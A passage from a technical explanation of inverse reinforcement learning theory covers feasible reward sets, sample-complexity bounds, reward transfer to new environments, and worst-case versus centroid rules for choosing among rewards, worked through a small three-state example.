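Most IRL methods pick one reward by some rule, such as the widest margin, so a theorem about the data they need applies only to that rule. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the feasible reward set itself. As before, each reward in it equals Ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) − c(s, a) for some state values Ψ and some penalties c on actions the expert doesn't take. The learner doesn't need to estimate Ψ or c, because every choice of them gives a feasible reward. It needs only the transition law and the expert's actions. If the learner keeps the same Ψ and c but uses an estimate P̂ and its own record of the expert's actions, the reward for each pair changes by at most

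c(s, a) × [1 if the learner wrongly thinks the expert takes a, otherwise 0] + γ | Σ (P − P̂)(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) |

The left-hand term disappears once the learner has asked for the expert's action in every state. One question per state is enough, because Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the learner can ask about any state. The other term shrinks as the learner samples more transitions from a simulator, which it can query at any state-action pair.

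Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough sample size. Suppose an environment has three states, two actions, random transitions and γ = 0.9, and the values Ψ lie between 0 and 10. For a fixed Ψ, about 89,000 samples of each state-action pair keep every reward within 0.05 of its correct value with 95% confidence. By the maximum-error bound, the regret is then at most 1. With γ = 0.99, the same limit on regret takes about 12,000 times as many samples, because the values can be ten times larger and the reward has to be ten times more accurate. The earlier three-state example has no randomness, so one sample of each pair is enough.

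Estimating rewards accurately for every Ψ at once takes more samples. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the gap between the estimated and true sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. This distance depends on the least favourable Ψ, so the learner has to estimate all the transition probabilities accurately rather than one average, and the number of samples per state-action pair grows with the number of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) reports that no earlier algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle a large state space.

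### The assumption behind the transfer guarantee

An accurate feasible set still contains rewards that fail in a new environment. Metelli and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the source environment, where the demonstrations come from, also explains what the expert would do in the target environment, where the learner will act. They consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, because an optimal expert's choice shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

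The assumption is very restrictive when rewards can depend on actions. In the three-state example, it fails if the odds in A change at all. Suppose left now leads to B with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.3. The expert would still go left. A reward of −9 for left in A, 1 in B and 0 elsewhere fits the original behaviour, because it makes both actions in A worth 0 under the original odds. With the new odds, left is worth −9 + 7.2 = −1.8 and right is worth 2.7. An agent with this reward goes right and loses 4.5 under the true reward.

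If rewards depend only on the state, the assumption holds even for the swapped controls, because the feasible rewards in both environments are those with R(B) ≥ R(C). But these include the zero reward, and a learner that picks it may still go the wrong way.

### Learning from fixed recordings

Few learners can start a simulator in any state and ask the expert what it would do there. Zhao and colleagues cover the case where the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes, each H steps long. One policy, which can be the expert's own, generates the states. In each state, the expert either shows its own action or says whether the recorded action is one it would take.

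Their learner estimates a reward for each choice of Ψ and c, and they compare it with the true feasible reward for the same Ψ and c. This is a stricter test than the Hausdorff distance, which matches each reward with the closest reward in the other set. They measure the error by the difference in value along the path of a chosen policy, so states the policy never visits don't count.

Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, these numbers of episodes are enough to bring the error below ε for every Ψ and c, with rewards between −1 and 1:

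| Data | Sufficient | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings | H⁴ S² C / ε² | H² S C min(S, A) / ε² |
| Learner explores for itself | H⁴ S² A / ε² | H³ S A min(S, A) / ε² |

In this table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the averaged ratio of visiting frequencies between the chosen policy and the recordings. The limits match in S, A and C when there are at least as many actions as states, but they still differ in H. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, which has a similar rate with fixed data.

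The theorem giving the rate for a learner that explores applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With three states, two actions and ten steps, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and reaching such precision would take more than 10³⁰ episodes. The result therefore describes how the requirement grows at extreme precision and is not a guide to how many episodes an experimenter should plan for.

The full feasible set may not be worth estimating from fixed recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves a negative result about the set as originally defined and concludes that it is not an interesting target in this setting.

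### Weak transferability

For a new transition law P′, Zhao and colleagues replace the averaged ratio with a maximum. Write d_h for the probability of being at a pair at step h. A policy π′ in the new environment is weakly transferable from the recording policy π with constant C if

d_h(s, a; P′, π′) / d_h(s, a; P, π) ≤ C for every pair and every step

The recordings must include every state-action pair that π′ uses, at the same step and not much less often than π′ uses it. If a near-optimal policy in the new environment meets this condition, about H⁴ S² A C / ε² episodes are enough for the transfer guarantee.

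For the optimal policy after the swap, C is again infinite if the recorded expert always goes left, and 100 if the expert slips 1% of the time. If the recordings come from a policy that chooses by coin toss, C is 2. A learner that can explore the old environment needs only that some policy there has a low ratio, and 2 is the lowest possible in this case.

The timing requirement can rule out small changes. If the new controls sometimes jam and leave the agent in A for another step, the agent may be in A at step 2. It could not have been there at that step in any recording, so the ratio is infinite.

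Even with a low ratio, the guarantee applies separately to each choice of Ψ and c. Under it, an agent planning with the estimated reward does nearly as well as one planning with the true feasible reward for the same Ψ and c. But the learner isn't given the Ψ and c that correspond to the expert's reward.

In the three-state example, the true reward and the shaped reward that sent the agent to C after the swap have the same penalties and differ only in Ψ. With unlimited data, the learner recovers both rewards exactly but still has no basis for choosing between them.

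### Normalising the reward

A noisy expert reveals the penalties, which leaves only Ψ to choose. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first fix Ψ with a normalisation. The designer picks an anchor, such as one action per state, and specifies its reward g(s). In medicine, the anchor might be giving no treatment, with a reward of 0.

To see why this is enough, substitute the anchor action a₀ into the formula for a noisy expert's reward with η = 1 and rearrange it:

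V(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

The only unknown is V, and the equation has one solution. The same formula then gives the reward of every other action.

The result depends on the anchor. If the designer sets the reward for going right to 0 in every state of the three-state example, B and C look equally good, and the learner has to explain the expert's preference with a reward of 9 for going left in A. After the swap, the agent goes left to C. If the designer instead sets the reward for going right to 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, the learner recovers the true reward and the agent goes right. Hao and colleagues state that they only study what happens after someone has chosen a normalisation and don't try to resolve the ambiguity.

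### Solving both environments together

The remaining error comes from estimating the reward from source data and from planning with an estimate of the target's transition law. The obvious method learns a reward, freezes it and then solves the target problem, so any mistake in the frozen reward carries over into the plan.

Hao and colleagues propose a coupled estimator, which searches for source and target values that satisfy both sets of equations at once, using test functions to detect where the equations fail. Both methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but when data is limited, the coupled method largely cancels the effect of solving the source equation imperfectly.

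The equation x = 1 + 0.9x, whose solution is 10, shows how the cancellation works. If a learner stops at an estimate of 9.5, the right-hand side is 9.55, which is 0.05 more than the estimate. Dividing this gap by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, the amount by which the estimate falls short of 10. The coupled method makes the same kind of correction to the reward it uses in the target.

The correction can't fix an incorrect transition law. Suppose the factor of 0.9 comes from a state that always leads back to itself, but the learner estimates the chance of returning at 99%. The equation becomes x = 1 + 0.891x, and the correction leads to about 9.17 instead of 10. Errors from estimating the source and target dynamics therefore affect both methods.

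The general guarantee is weaker than this local analysis. For both methods, the squared error in the target's action values is at most a constant times 1/√n₁ plus a constant times 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recorded transitions in the source and target. The regret bound is proportional to the unsquared error, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The bound also grows as the target agent becomes less random. It requires that the source data cover what a good target policy does, a condition much like weak transferability, and that the finite set of functions the learner considers include the true solutions.

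The experiment used a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The researchers changed how patients' conditions evolved to create the target, and used no treatment as the anchor. The learner had 25,000 target episodes but only 2,500 source episodes, each 20 steps long. The noise level in the table is 1/η for the target agent, and the expert's is 1:

| Target noise level | Regret, separate | Regret, coupled | Squared value error, separate | Squared value error, coupled |
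|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Coupling greatly improved the estimated values but reduced regret by only 1% to 4%. A variant that started from the separate solution and learned a joint correction also had a regret of 0.168 at the lowest noise level, although its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the separate method. More accurate rewards didn't correspond to better decisions here. All the methods used the same anchor, so the comparison doesn't show how much a wrong anchor would worsen the results.

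### Choosing for the worst case

A designer who can't justify an anchor may still have to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from what the learner will be used for. For each possible decision, they find the feasible reward under which that decision does worst, then choose the decision with the smallest worst loss. For planning in a new environment, the loss is regret:

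choose π′ to minimise: max over feasible R of Regret(π′; R, P′)

They call the smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that purpose. If it is too large, no policy is safe for every feasible reward, and the designer should look for more evidence. A learner that just picks any feasible reward would not detect this problem.

The Rob-ReL algorithm predicts how much better one given policy is than another, which is a simpler problem than planning. It uses imperfect demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories or policies. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint, so its error is at most half the range. With enough data, its worst-case error is within ε of the lowest possible. The amount of data required grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

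In the demonstration, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road. The task was to predict how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left, and the correct answer was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence were consistent with any answer from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by up to 0.82. An arbitrary choice of feasible reward could have been off by twice as much. Because the range includes zero, the evidence wasn't enough to tell which policy Alice preferred.

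In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli note that planning for the worst case is computationally difficult in general and can be too cautious. It also needs a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise every policy has an infinite worst-case loss. The usual limit keeps every reward between −1 and 1, but they object that nobody knows what bias this introduces.

### Averaging over feasible rewards

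The centroid method instead minimises average regret over the feasible rewards. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid. An ordinary planner can find that policy.

The answer depends on how the average weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the values and penalties so that every policy an expert might show has equal weight. The policies have equal weight in the source environment, but may not in the target.

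Their limits also make the centroid easy to calculate. Ψ is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. The penalties all have the same average, so after rescaling, the centroid for an optimal expert is:

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited
- 0 for any other action in such a state
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in an unvisited state

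For a noisy expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π(a | s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is log π(a | s) minus the largest value of log π over the actions in that state.

A learner can estimate these rewards from demonstrations alone, without knowing the source dynamics. If the expert is optimal, the learner has to see each visited state only once. If the expert visits 100 states, each with a probability of at least 10% per recording, 76 recordings are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. The learner needs far more recordings from a noisy expert, because it has to estimate the probability of even the rarest action. With 100 states, five actions, the same 10% minimum and no action rarer than 5%, the theorem requires about 36 million recordings to get within 0.1.

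Lazzati and Metelli tested the exact centroids on a 10 × 10 grid where the target reversed every arrow control. The resulting agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. It behaved much like an agent designed to match the expert's visiting frequencies as closely as possible, except that it treated all visited states as equally important. The simulations show what the method does, but they don't test whether an expert with a particular reward would have approved of the agent's behaviour.

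### When feasible rewards disagree

The swapped controls show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the expert is optimal and the learner knows its whole policy under the original controls, including its actions in B and C. Two extreme kinds of reward can explain why the expert goes left in A. If the expert values being in B, it should go right once the controls are swapped, but if it likes the action left for its own sake, it should still go left.

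If every reward lies between −1 and 1, going left after the swap can lose up to 20. This happens when B is worth 1 per step, C is worth −1, and left costs 1 while right earns 1. Going right can lose at most 4, because an expert who liked left could gain only a little from it in a single step. The policy with the smallest worst loss goes right with probability 5/6:

| Rule | Choice in A | Largest possible regret | Regret under the true reward |
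|---|---|---|---|
| Use any feasible reward | left or right | 20 | 0 or 9 |
| Minimise the worst regret | right, 5/6 of the time | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Average over rewards from −1 to 1 | right | 4 | 0 |
| Use the centroid | left | 20 | 9 |

The centroid gives the expert's action in each state a reward of 1. Going left is then worth 1 + 9 = 10 and going right is worth 9, so the agent repeats the expert's action and ends up in C. If the demonstrations had never included C, the centroid would have assigned C a reward of ½ per step. Going left would then be worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the agent would go right. It would prefer B only because the demonstrations show what the expert does there, so extra demonstrations in C would make the decision worse.

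The two rules that limit each reward do better here because the limit keeps the one-off reward in A small but lets the rewards in B and C add up over time, which favours the true explanation. If the designer allowed rewards of up to 10 in A, going left could lose 36 and going right 38, and the policy with the smallest worst-case loss would choose left or right with nearly equal probability. If the expert liked the action left itself and didn't care about B or C, the centroid would be the only rule in the table certain to have no regret.

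The worst-case rule bounds the loss for any reward within the assumed limits, while the centroid is best only on average over its own set of rewards and can fail badly for a particular expert. More recordings of the same choice in A would improve neither rule. Watching the expert once under the swapped controls would show which way to go, and Villin and colleagues collect their limited number of demonstrations in environments that can provide such evidence.
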